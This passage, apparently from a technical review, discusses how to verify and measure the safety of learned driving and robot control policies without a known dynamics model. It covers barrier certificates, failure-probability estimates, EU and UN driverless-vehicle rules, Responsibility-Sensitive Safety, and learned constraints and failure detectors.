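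A safety proof can assume that disturbances are bounded, but the noise may exceed a bound tight enough to be useful. A lidar with a range of 200 m cannot overstate a gap by more than 200 m, but a proof that allows for an error that large will never succeed. Gupta and Hwang set their model's error margin at three standard deviations, which a normally distributed error exceeds about once in 370 readings. At ten independent readings a second, the proof's assumption would fail about every 37 seconds. A bound of six standard deviations would hold for about a year and a half in one car in constant use, but for only about 14 hours across a fleet of 1,000.

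A bound on behaviour works similarly. If engineers assume that oncoming drivers stay in their lane, they may be able to prove that the car never hits an oncoming vehicle. This is useful because it rules out a fault in the policy when the assumption holds. But the proof gives no information about how often drivers cross the line, and the risk to the passengers depends on that.

Removing the time limit can make probabilities uninformative too. A car with a one-in-a-million chance of crashing on each trip will eventually crash, with probability 1, if it makes trips forever. Some of Zhi and colleagues' lower bounds on the probability of staying safe forever approached zero, so they also computed bounds for a fixed number of steps.

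### "Unknown" for a policy that never fails

A verifier that lacks the exact dynamics can add an error margin to its model. But a margin wide enough to cover the true dynamics may also allow crashes that could never happen.

Suppose the brakes deliver 6 m/s², so the car always stops 3.75 m short of the obstacle. The verifier has only a fitted model, which predicts the distance covered in each tenth of a second to within a stated margin. The car takes 3 seconds, or 30 steps, to stop after the obstacle appears, and a sound verifier has to allow for all 30 errors pointing the same way. With a margin of 0.10 m per step, the errors could add up to 3 m. The car would still stop at least 0.75 m short, so the proof succeeds. With a margin of 0.15 m, they could add up to 4.5 m, and the final gap could be anywhere from −0.75 to 8.25 m. The verifier then returns "unknown", even though the real car always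 stops 3.75 m short.

If the errors were independent and spread evenly between −0.15 and 0.15 m, they would mostly cancel, and their total would rarely exceed 1.5 m. A yes-or-no method cannot use this fact because it has to account for every possible combination of errors, however improbable.

Zhi and colleagues ran into this problem even though they knew the dynamics. At a low level of sensor noise, none of their simulated runs failed on two of the tasks, one of which was balancing a pole on a cart, yet the search for a barrier certificate ended in "unknown" on both. They resolved the two cases with a relaxed certificate. An ordinary certificate requires every state with B ≤ 0 to be followed by another such state. The relaxed one requires the first two states of each run to have B ≤ 0, and any two consecutive states with B ≤ 0 to be followed by a third. It still proves safety, but it lets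 B rise above zero in places where the ordinary conditions would forbid it.

So "unknown" sometimes reflects a weak method, and a better method can remove it. For reachability, that method is the splitting that Marzari and colleagues describe. But splitting doesn't reduce the 0.15 m in the car example, which comes from not knowing the dynamics. Only better data or more knowledge of the car would.

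An answer of "unknown" is harmless for a single policy, since nobody should put a car on the road based on it. But if every realistic policy gets that answer, a manufacturer will need other evidence to choose between two policies or to decide whether to release one.

### Without an unsafe set there is nothing to prove

The previous four arguments concern the transition model. The unsafe set is more basic because it is part of the claim being verified. "No run enters the unsafe set" is neither true nor false until someone defines the set.

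If the set of unsafe states is empty, every policy passes. The constant function B = −1 then satisfies all the conditions for a barrier certificate, because there is no unsafe state where B must be positive. An incomplete set causes a less obvious version of the same error. If it includes collisions with cars but not with cyclists, a correct proof may still certify a policy that hits cyclists.

Methods that don't need a transition model usually still assume that the unsafe set is known. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* takes the unsafe region as given. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* makes no assumption about the dynamics but assumes a known function whose value shows whether a state is safe.

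Strong and colleagues use "safe set" in a different sense, for the states from which the system can stay within its constraints forever. They remark that such sets are often unavailable in practice, but they take the constraints themselves as given. For the braking car, the constraint is that the gap must not be negative, and the safe set contains the states in which the gap is at least as long as the car's stopping distance. Data about the car can help locate the boundary of the safe set, but it can't show that touching the obstacle is bad.

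Prashant and Easwaran address the definition itself by using labels for whole runs. But their experiments test this only weakly, because they first fixed a set of unsafe states for each of the two simulated tasks.

A good reply to this argument is that a requirement can be definitely true or false of any run even when nobody can list the states that would violate it. Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2019), in *Towards Verifiable and Safe Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the learner has neither the transition probabilities nor the rule that assigns labels to states, and observes only the label of its current state. The engineer can still write a requirement in terms of labels, such as "never reach a state labelled *collision*". The paper uses linear temporal logic for this, a formal language for statements about sequences of events.

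The argument is therefore decisive only when nobody can recognise a failure. If a labeller can reliably tell safe states from unsafe ones, the engineer has a proposition to verify but still lacks a way to prove it, because the labels of unvisited states are unknown.

### A single failure still refutes safety

An engineer can still show that a policy is unsafe without equations for the dynamics or a complete unsafe set. One allowed run that ends in a collision disproves the claim that no run does, provided someone recognises that outcome as a failure.

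Testing can therefore answer a question that a proof tool leaves open, as it did in the noisiest of Zhi and colleagues' experiments, where the search for a certificate had ended in "unknown".

A crash refutes a safety claim only if the run starts from a state the claim covers. A crash in a run that starts at 40 m/s does not refute a claim about cars that start at 14 to 15 m/s. A crash in a simulator shows that the car is unsafe in that simulator, but the engineer needs some reason to think the real car would behave the same way. The labeller can also be wrong, for instance if it reports contact when a plastic bag blows against the bumper.

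A refutation is most useful for repair, since the recorded run shows where the policy went wrong. It is much less useful for deciding whether to deploy the policy, because one crash refutes a policy whether it crashes on one trip in ten or one in ten million. After a repair, the engineer again has a policy with no known failures and no proof that it is safe.

### Trading the model for representative runs

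Recent work in this area is motivated first by the lack of a transition model. Prashant and Easwaran observe that classical proofs are hard to apply when the transition function is unavailable, or when the environment is too complex to approximate that function. Guo and colleagues make the same complaint, along with the one about deterministic policies.

*RAVE* adds two approximation strategies to existing verification techniques so that they can handle unknown transition functions and policies with random actions. Its guarantee applies at runtime, and tests on three reinforcement learning tasks supported it. Prashant and Easwaran instead do not try to prove that every run is safe. They allow a small probability that the policy violates its safety requirement, and they use sampled runs to bound that probability.

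Quantitative verification without a model is based on this second approach. The engineer must be able to run the policy, which replaces the transition model, and to recognise failure, which replaces the written unsafe set. The test conditions must also be representative of the conditions in use, which replaces the need for bounds on every possible disturbance.

The braking car crashes exactly when its deceleration is below 5 m/s², so its failure probability is the share of encounters in which that happens. Suppose the engineers run 2,000 braking tests on roads they choose at random from those the car will use, and 20 tests end in a collision with a foam obstacle. They can then estimate the failure probability at 1 percent without measuring the deceleration. The two cars with noisy sensors got the same yes-or-no verdict, but their failure probabilities are very different.

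Samari and colleagues warn that a guarantee that only limits the probability of failure cannot exclude rare but critical violations, which may be unacceptable in some applications. Such a guarantee involves two probabilities. The first is the chance that a run fails, which the engineer claims is at most the tolerance ε. The second is the chance δ that an unlucky sample makes this claim wrong. The second remains even if the car is completely deterministic, because the engineer chose the test conditions at random. The formulas that connect ε and δ to the number of runs do not require a model of the dynamics.

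They do need the test runs to come from the same distribution as the runs in use. For a car, this is a substantial assumption about roads, weather and other people, although Prashant and Easwaran call their version of it trivial. If the engineers run all their braking tests in a dry July, when deceleration never falls below 6 m/s², they will record no collisions, even if they add another 10,000 runs. In January the same car may meet roads that allow only 4 m/s², where it will hit the obstacle every time.

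## Why driving and robotics need a measured risk, and which measure to report

No driving policy can avoid every collision on a public road, and European law does not demand it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving driverless vehicles in the EU. When another vehicle cuts in front, a driverless car has to avoid a collision only if it has enough time to brake. The regulation expresses this as time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. For a car whose passengers are seated and belted, it assumes 0.1 s before braking starts, 0.3 s for the brakes to reach full force, and then a deceleration of 6 m/s². At a closing speed of v m/s, the shortest time to collision at which the car must still avoid a crash is

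v/(2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3/2 seconds

At 50 km/h this is 1.41 s. If a driver cuts in closer than that, the rule does not require the car to avoid the crash. If a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, the car only has to lower its impact speed by at least 20 km/h.

An absolute rule against collisions is more realistic in a narrower setting. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h to avoid any collision with something that crosses their path or cuts in. Some risk remains on the open road, and a regulator needs to know how large it is.

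Developers need a number too, because they often have to choose between policies that all fail sometimes. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) analyzes three networks for the same simulated task of moving four blocks, which can drop onto the table at random. The policy fails if too many blocks end up on the table. A yes-or-no method would classify all three networks as unsafe, but their worst-case failure probabilities differ: between 37 and 41 percent for the smallest, between 25 and 27 percent for the middle one, and between 17 and 19 percent for the largest.

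Safety also competes with speed. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, assessed a policy that steers a small underwater robot into a docking cage. Its training rewarded fast docking but not safety, and the policy scored poorly on safety. Krasowski's intersection check had the opposite problem. It prevented the car from causing collisions but often left it waiting.

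Suppose a warehouse robot can run one of two policies. One makes 60 deliveries an hour with two collisions per million deliveries, and the other makes 40 an hour with one collision per million. The faster policy makes 50% more deliveries per hour but has three times as many collisions per hour. With these figures, a manager can weigh the extra deliveries against the extra collisions.

Finally, people judge driverless cars against human drivers, who would fail yes-or-no verification. The European Commission defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than in a manually driven vehicle doing a comparable job.

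The comparison with human drivers depends on which drivers the manufacturer chooses. The regulation mentions both accident data, which include drunk and distracted drivers, and data on competent and careful driving. If all drivers together caused ten deaths per billion kilometres and careful drivers caused four, a driverless car that caused six would be safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one. An overall figure can also hide who bears the risk, because the total could fall if a car protected its passengers much better but hit more cyclists.

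### What the standards and rules ask for

Of the main driving rules discussed here, only the EU regulation suggests a figure for the whole vehicle. A footnote gives an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A fleet of 1,000 cars in constant use would take about 14 months to drive that many hours. The 2026 amendment kept this figure. The regulation requires manufacturers to set their own acceptance criteria, but they may use another metric if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk.

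The United Nations' vehicle standards forum approved new rules for automated driving in June 2026. They require a driverless vehicle to pose no unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules are set out in two texts, a global technical regulation and a UN Regulation, and neither draft relied on a numerical limit. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note on the global technical regulation, describes a framework with no single performance threshold, which instead emphasises a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, described both drafts similarly, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

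The UN Regulation was still pending in early December 2026, although UN News had expected the rules to take effect within about a month. The United Nations (2026) circulated the draft, numbered 185, on 30 July and gave countries six months to object. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) proposed that manufacturers explain how they determine the level of a competent and careful driver. They could use different approaches, such as comparing the car with a model of a reference driver or judging its behaviour, so two manufacturers could both meet the standard with results that nobody can compare.

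Industry standards mostly leave the figure to the manufacturer as well. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the car's sensing or decisions are not good enough. Under it, the manufacturer chooses a criterion for the remaining risk and derives test targets from that criterion. ISO 34502 (2022) gives a framework for testing automated driving in scenarios but sets no overall failure probability. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case but no particular accident rate.

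Robot standards also set numerical limits, but for narrower purposes. ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard revised in 2025, covers the force and pressure a robot may exert on a person and the reliability of functions such as the emergency stop. A common reliability level for these functions, performance level d, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. It doesn't limit how often a learned policy may make an emergency stop necessary. ISO 13482, for personal care robots, relies mainly on the manufacturer's assessment of each hazard.

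One good reason to leave the threshold open is that a limit on deaths per hour that suits a city taxi makes little sense for a robot arm that could break a finger but is unlikely to kill anyone. However, a manufacturer that picks both the measure and the threshold can pick the measure that makes its product look best.

### The measures compared

In the formulas below, H is the time horizon, s₀ is the starting state, and D is the distribution of starting states and conditions in use.

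| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Failure probability per run | p = P(failure within H), with conditions drawn from D |
| Failure probability from a given state | p(s) = P(failure within H, given s₀ = s) |
| Expected cost | J = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …], where cₜ is the cost at step t and γ is the discount |
| Margin | m = the smallest value of g(sₜ) during the run, where g is negative in unsafe states |
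| Share of inputs that trigger a forbidden action | volume of {x in X : N(x) in Y} ÷ volume of X |

For most cars and robots, the failure probability over a stated period is the best main figure to report. Engineers can estimate it by counting failed runs, and regulators can compare it with human records. It is meaningful only when reported with the period and the conditions D.

A probability per run suits a machine that repeats one task, such as a delivery. Vehicles that make trips of different lengths need a rate, which is the expected number of failures divided by the hours or miles driven. Two cars that each crash once in 100,000 hours have the same hourly rate, but if one averages 20 mph and the other 40 mph, the slower car crashes once in 2 million miles and the faster one once in 4 million. Time spent stopped in traffic can also lower a car's hourly rate. Miles are usually the better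 measure for passenger cars, because passengers want to cover a distance, while hours suit a robot that works in one place.

**Failure from a given state.** The per-run figure p is the average of the failure probability p(s) over the starting states in D, so it can be low even when one start is dangerous, such as the warehouse robot's rarely used charging bay. Reporting the largest p(s) avoids this but requires a bound for every starting state. Zhi and colleagues define probabilistic safety in this stricter way, but they summarise their experiments by averaging the bounds over 10,000 randomly chosen starting states.

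**Expected cost** can reflect the severity of failures, unlike a failure probability. But if a scraped shelf has a cost of 1 and an injury has a cost of 1,000, one scrape in ten runs and one injury in 10,000 runs both give an expected cost of 0.1 per run, and few people would regard these as equally acceptable.

If the cost is 1 at the first failure and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 1, the expected cost equals the failure probability. Reinforcement learning often uses a smaller γ. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a crash after one minute adds only 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.24 percent of what an immediate crash adds. The discounted cost can therefore be very small even for a policy that crashes on every run.

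**Margin.** If g is the gap to the nearest obstacle, m is the smallest gap during the run. Two policies might each complete 1,000 runs without a collision, one always staying at least 2 meters from obstacles and the other coming within 5 centimeters. An engineer could tell them apart by their margins but not by their failure counts, which are both zero. The engineer could report, for example, that the gap stayed above 0.5 meters in 99 percent of runs.

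Distance alone can be misleading, because a 10 m gap closes in 5 s at 2 m/s but in 0.5 s at 20 m/s. Time to collision accounts for the closing speed. The EU regulation requires a car turning across traffic that has the right of way to leave the other driver enough time to react within 1.5 s and brake no harder than 3 m/s².

The failure probability is the chance that m is negative, and working it out from a record of positive margins requires further assumptions. The measure also requires someone to write down g, and a labeller that can only tell whether a run was safe cannot supply g.

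### Why the horizon matters

A policy that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the first failure, given that none has happened yet, the chance of a failure within an hour is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)³⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5 percent. The same policy gives very different figures over other periods:

| Period | Steps | Chance of at least one failure |
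|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 600 | 0.06% |
| 10 minutes | 6,000 | 0.6% |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 3.5% |
| 8 hours | 288,000 | 25% |
| 1 week without a break | 6,048,000 | 99.8% |

A company could truthfully advertise this policy as 99.9999 percent safe per decision, even though a robot that ran it all week would almost certainly fail. The EU's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would allow about one death in 360 billion decisions.

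The calculation also depends on how the engineers count failures. If they count every step in which a robot is touching a shelf, and each contact lasts 10 s, one accident counts as 100 failed steps. A rate of one failed step in a million then means one accident every 100 million steps. The chance of an accident within an hour is about 0.036 percent, roughly a hundredth of the figure in the table.

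### Counting unsafe inputs

A verifier that checks single decisions can also measure how much of the input region leads to an unsafe choice, instead of stopping at the first bad input. For the robot with an obstacle ahead, the input region X contains the possible lidar readings, and the unsafe set Y contains the outputs that choose "forward". An exact method divides X into pieces until it can classify every piece, then adds up the volumes of the unsafe ones. Computing this total exactly is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a 3-SAT problem.

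In their July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues compare an exact method with faster approximations on a policy for aircraft collision avoidance. The exact method took 6,352 s. RF-ProVe, a sampling method, took 0.3 s and found 90.5 percent of the unsafe region, with an error of 0.06 percent. PREMAP, which computes bounds on the region, took 12.8 s and found 90.8 percent with no error. RF-ProVe had a larger advantage on a harder task, Dubin's rejoin, where it found 90.1 percent of the region in 66 s and PREMAP found 78.7 percent in 656 s.

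RF-ProVe found 90.5 percent of the unsafe inputs, so it missed nearly a tenth of them. That may be enough to decide where a policy needs more training, but not to claim that the policy is safe everywhere outside the region it found.

Even an exact share of inputs is not a probability of harm, because some inputs occur far more often than others. For example, one robot's network might wrongly choose "forward" on 2 percent of X, but on readings that occur in only one decision in a million. Another network might make the same mistake on 0.01 percent of X, but on readings from the entrance to a busy aisle, which occur in one decision in 1,000. The second network would make the mistake 1,000 times as often, even though it does so on a share of X that is 200 times smaller.

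To correct for this, an engineer can weight each input by how often it occurs. If q(x) is the probability density of inputs in use,

P(forbidden action) = ∫ q(x) dx, taken over the unsafe inputs

The density q depends on the policy, since a robot's earlier actions determine what it sees next. The result is only the chance of a wrong action in one decision. A robot that wrongly moves forward when it is 3 m from a shelf can correct itself a tenth of a second later, while the same mistake at 5 cm causes a collision. To estimate the chance of harm, the engineer needs either a transition model or complete runs.

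### Weighting starting states by how often they occur

Dong and colleagues apply this kind of weighting to starting states and use reachability analysis to determine what follows from each one. They divide the starting states into cells C₁, C₂ and so on, and calculate

G(C₁) × [1 − P(safe from C₁)] + G(C₂) × [1 − P(safe from C₂)] + …

G is the fraction of runs that start in a given cell. The paper calls G a probability density, but its values must be probabilities that add up to 1 for the total to be a probability. The paper also calls the total "reliability", although it is a failure probability, so lower is better.

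If the enclosure of the states reachable from a cell touches the docking cage where it should not, the cell counts as unsafe and adds its full weight to the failure figure. If a robot starts 90 percent of its runs in one cell, 9 percent in a second and 1 percent in a third, and only the third is unsafe, the failure figure is 1 percent. Without the weights, it would be one third.

Dong and colleagues applied the method to 500 starting states of the underwater robot, using data from a real water tank. The estimate was more pessimistic than one from ordinary random simulation, because an enclosure can touch the cage even if no real run would. With the original version of their reachability program, POLAR, this effect was so large that almost every starting cell looked unsafe. Their improved version reduced it with tighter enclosures and cut average computing time from 129 s to 6.7 s. To avoid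 damaging the robot, they ran physical tests only from starting points that the analysis had found safe, so those tests could not show how often the policy fails from other starting points.

The weights came from starting the robot at random positions, and the distribution stabilized as the number of samples grew. This shows that there were enough samples to describe those random starts, but a robot on a real mission may start from some of those positions more or less often.

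Data alone can determine the weights but not the verdict on each cell. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs complete information about the environment and its dynamics, and they suggest approximations as future work.

### A number can still require a model

Many quantitative methods have the same limitation. *Probabilistic model checking* calculates failure probabilities from a complete transition model. Let p_k(s) be the probability of reaching the unsafe set within k steps from state s. It is 1 if s is unsafe. For a safe state, p₀(s) = 0 and

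p_{k+1}(s) = the sum over all next states s′ of T(s′ | s, π(s)) × p_k(s′)

A simple model of a warehouse robot might have only three states, "clear", "person near" and "collision". From "clear", there is a 1 percent chance that a person is near at the next step. From "person near", there is a 0.1 percent chance of a collision and a 90 percent chance of returning to "clear"; otherwise the person stays near. The probability of a collision within one step is 0.001 from "person near" and 0 from "clear". From "clear", it is 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 within two steps and about 0.000021 within three. A program can repeat this calculation for any number of steps.

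The arithmetic is exact, but the calculated risk is accurate only if the model is. If the true chance of a collision when a person is nearby is 0.4 percent, the real risk over those three steps is about four times the calculated risk.

Zhi and colleagues avoid enumerating states by using a barrier function, which also works for continuous motion. For a limited time of T steps, they let the expected value of B rise by up to a constant c at each step, which their certificate for unlimited time does not allow. B must be at least 0 everywhere and at least λ in the unsafe set. The probability of staying safe for T steps is then at least

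1 − (B(s₀) + cT)/λ

With λ = 1, B(s₀) = 0.01 and c = 10⁻⁶, a controller that takes ten steps a second stays safe for an hour with probability at least 95.4 percent. After 27.5 hours, this lower bound falls to zero and gives no information. The true probability of staying safe may still be high, so Zhi and colleagues also compute upper bounds. If the lower and upper bounds are close together, both must be close to the true probability.

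A useful certificate of this kind is hard to find because many functions satisfy the conditions but give a bound of zero. Zhi and colleagues therefore simulate the system and train B to match the observed safety rate. This tightened the bounds by up to 47.5 percent compared with ordinary training. The bound stays valid even if the simulations are unrepresentative, because a separate program still checks the conditions. As with the certificate for unlimited time, that check requires the dynamics, the noise distribution and the unsafe set.

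The block-moving results from Vinzent and colleagues come from a third technique, which builds a simplified system by grouping states that satisfy the same conditions, such as "x + y is at most 1". The program calculates the highest failure probability in this simplified system. This is an upper bound on the real failure probability, so if it is below the chosen limit, the policy meets the limit. Otherwise, the program checks whether the real policy could follow the dangerous paths it found. If not, it splits the groups more finely and tries again. The dangerous paths confirmed as real give a lower bound on the failure probability.

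Vinzent and colleagues tested 32 combinations of task and network, allowing 12 hours and 4 GB of memory for each. The program finished on 16. In ten of these, it found that the policy's worst-case failure probability was at least 95 percent. On some of the others its bounds were wide, and for every policy that moved packages by truck, it showed only that the probability was between 10 and 100 percent. Of the general-purpose probabilistic model checkers tested, only one finished any case, and it finished just one.

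These were small puzzles with whole-number states, and the networks had at most 64 units in each of two hidden layers. The program had the exact probability of every random event, including each dropped block, and a formula for the unsafe states, such as a limit on the number of blocks on the table.

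## Deciding what counts as unsafe when no list is given

To estimate a failure probability from test runs, engineers need a way to decide which runs failed. They can write a rule, label recordings, infer a rule from how careful people behave, or train a detector on examples. These options are ordered roughly by how much engineers have to specify in writing, from most to least.

### Written rules

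The simplest rule is that a run fails if the car touches anything. This rule counts being hit from behind at a red light as a failure, but not forcing a cyclist into a ditch without contact.

A minimum time to collision catches many near misses, but it misses the danger of one vehicle following another too closely at the same speed. If a car follows 2 m behind a lorry and both are doing 20 m/s, the closing speed is zero, so the time to collision is infinite. But the car will hit the lorry if the lorry brakes hard.

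Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, covers this case. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, built it at the company Mobileye from five common-sense rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take the right of way when others have not given it, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another. The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum following distance:

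d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max), or zero if this is negative

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the front car brakes at up to b_max, while the rear car accelerates at up to a during its response time and then brakes at b_min or harder. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers.

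Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car needs 47 m to stop and the front car 25 m, so the gap must be at least 22 m.

When the gap is shorter than this, the rear car has to brake at b_min or harder after its response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does so never hits the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies this result and one for cars driving towards each other. RSS also sets a sideways distance. As *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains, a situation counts as dangerous only if both distances are too short, so a car can safely drive alongside another in the next lane.

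The answer depends heavily on the assumed braking. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², the rear car needs a gap of 27 m, and a car following at 22 m could hit it. Engineers could raise b_max to be safe, but in the limit the formula treats the car ahead as already stopped and requires the full 47 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say normal traffic could not flow under such a rule, and they want regulators to choose the values. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method, adds that the required responses can be harsh for passengers.

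RSS can label a recorded run without a transition model, using only the vehicles' positions and speeds and the assumed parameters. But drivers who violate RSS by following at 21 m usually arrive safely, so counting every short gap as a failure would give a rate far above the collision rate. Another driver can also create a short gap by cutting in. It makes more sense to count the times the car failed to respond properly.

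Even then, the count leaves out some of the risk to passengers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a car that never causes an accident, but a passenger can also be hurt in a crash someone else causes. A safety report should therefore include the total number of collisions as well.

Engineers can write rules about the order or timing of events in temporal logic, using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and set a minimum probability that each rule holds. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "always not collision" with a required probability above 0.99. That threshold could still allow a car to crash on nearly one left turn in 100, which nobody would accept, so the threshold matters as much as the formula.

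Signal temporal logic adds measured quantities and time limits. It can express a rule such as "whenever a person is within 1 m, the robot slows to below 0.3 m/s within half a second". It also gives each run a *robustness* score, which extends the margin to such rules. If the rule is that the gap must stay at or above 0.5 m, a run whose smallest gap is 0.62 m scores 0.12, and one whose smallest is 0.41 m scores −0.09.

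It is easy to write a formula that doesn't mean what its author intended. Manganaris and colleagues describe an office robot that must never be in the conference room while the room is busy. They print the rule as

□ C_busy ⇒ ¬C

where □ means "always", C_busy means that the room is busy, and ¬C means that the robot is not in it. By the usual convention, □ applies only to the symbol right after it. The formula then requires only that, if the room is busy forever, the robot is not in it at the start. A robot that starts in the storage room and later drives into a meeting satisfies this. The intended rule is □(C_busy ⇒ ¬C). Engineers can catch such slips by running the checker on a few recordings whose correct label is obvious.

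### Labels on whole runs

Prashant and Easwaran use labels for whole runs or parts of runs, whereas most earlier work on quantitative safety uses labels for individual states.

In their example, a car may average at most 13.5 m/s over any minute. In one run it drives at 10 m/s for 30 seconds and then at 16 m/s for 30 seconds, which averages 13 m/s and is allowed. In another it drives at 10 m/s for 20 seconds and then at 16 m/s for 40 seconds, which averages 14 m/s and is not allowed. Both runs contain the same two speeds, so if an engineer labels 16 m/s as unsafe, the first run wrongly fails, and if the engineer labels it as safe, the second wrongly passes.

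Harm to people can also build up over time. A care robot's pressure on a patient's arm may be harmless for a second but cause an injury after ten minutes. A few lines of code can label the speed example, but a person may have to judge whether a robot handled a patient too roughly.

A label on a whole run doesn't show when the danger began. In the second run above, for example, the 20 seconds at 10 m/s were harmless. The missing timing doesn't affect estimates of failure probability, which need only one label per run, but it makes repair harder and complicates methods that use labelled runs to build a barrier over states.

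The labeller can also miss a failure because the recording stops too early. If the recording ends at 60 seconds and the car hits a wall at 61, the run counts as safe. Engineers can check for this by extending a sample of runs and seeing whether any labels change.

### Constraints inferred from demonstrations

For some tasks, it is easier to show safe behaviour than to define it. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid terrain that would flip it over. An experienced driver can do this without being able to describe the terrain precisely.

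*Inverse constraint learning* tries to recover the rule from the driver's behaviour. It needs recordings of safe expert runs and a reward function that describes what the experts were trying to achieve. It then looks for behaviour that would have earned more reward but that the experts avoided:

1. Train a policy to maximise the reward with no safety constraint. In a forest, this policy drives straight through the trees.
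2. Train a classifier to tell the states this policy visits from those the experts visit, and forbid the states that only the policy visits.
3. Train a new policy that respects the constraint, compare it with the experts again, and repeat.

Qadri and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, this procedure finds all the states from which the experts' vehicle cannot avoid hitting a tree, not only the trees themselves. Control engineers call this larger set the *backward reachable tube*. An expert who never hits a tree also never enters a state from which hitting one is inevitable. The demonstrations therefore look the same whether the expert means to avoid only the trees or the whole tube, so no algorithm can tell from them which the expert meant.

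When the braking car is moving at 15 m/s and already decelerating at 6 m/s², the learned constraint would forbid every gap shorter than the stopping distance of 18.75 m, instead of only gaps below zero.

Qadri and colleagues tested this with a simulated car driving around a circular obstacle. They collected about 200 demonstrations each from an agile version of the car and a version that could change speed and direction less. In both cases, the learned constraint resembled the backward reachable tube, which they had computed separately from the known dynamics. For the agile car, that tube was close to the obstacle itself. They suggest that the distinction had gone unnoticed because earlier studies commonly used agile systems.

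The learned constraint therefore depends on the machine that gave the demonstrations. Suppose the 18.75 m limit is applied to a car that can brake at 8 m/s². At 15 m/s and 16 m from the obstacle, this car can still stop with 1.9 m to spare, but the constraint marks the run as a failure. At the same speed, a car that can brake at only 4 m/s² needs 28.1 m to stop, so it is certain to crash if it is 20 m from the obstacle. The constraint marks this run as a failure only when the car gets closer and enters the forbidden set, which is too late to prevent the crash.

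Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from machines with different dynamics and keeping only the states that every learned constraint forbids. Those states would be closer to the true failure set, but the method requires several machines and experts for each.

Experts also avoid some states for reasons unrelated to safety. The proof assumes that the experts sometimes visit every safe state, which real people don't do. If warehouse drivers avoid a short aisle because it is noisy, and the reward function doesn't include noise, the algorithm will treat the aisle as dangerous. Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors in their experiment to the experts' limited coverage of states. In test results, this problem appears as many violations in which nothing bad happened.

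The algorithm can also miss a real hazard. If a staircase lies in a corridor that leads nowhere useful, the experts and the trained policy may never go there, so the data contain no evidence that the stairs are off limits. This becomes dangerous when a new task requires the robot to use that corridor.

### Detectors trained on examples

An engineer can also train a neural network on examples of failure and let it learn what they have in common. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) did this for a robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. A spill is easy to recognize, even though nobody has a usable formula for how loose sweets move in a soft bag.

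The researchers recorded 1,300 runs: 1,000 with random actions, 150 careful demonstrations and 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets. From these they trained a *world model*, a network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how it changes after each action. They labelled the images that showed a spill by hand and trained a classifier to recognise spills from the latent state. Finally, they used reinforcement learning inside the world model to find the states from which a spill was unavoidable.

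Recognising a failure is easier than foreseeing one. In a related simulated task, the robot had to lift a block without knocking over its neighbours. The reachability analysis flagged the failure at step 14, when the neighbouring blocks began to tip. The classifier recognised it at step 28, after they had fallen. An override needs the earlier warning, but the classifier is enough for estimating a failure probability from complete recordings.

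Nakamura and colleagues used their system to override a policy they had deliberately trained on risky demonstrations. The robot spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the override and in 4 with it. In three of those four, it dropped a single sweet.

The researchers had trained the system only on red Skittles bags. It still prevented spills with green and purple bags and with a black cloth on the table, but it failed with bags of M&M's, which are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the network recognised the M&M's bags as similar to the Skittles bags but could not predict how they would move. A classifier might still have labelled the M&M's recordings correctly afterwards, because the spilled sweets were visible in them.

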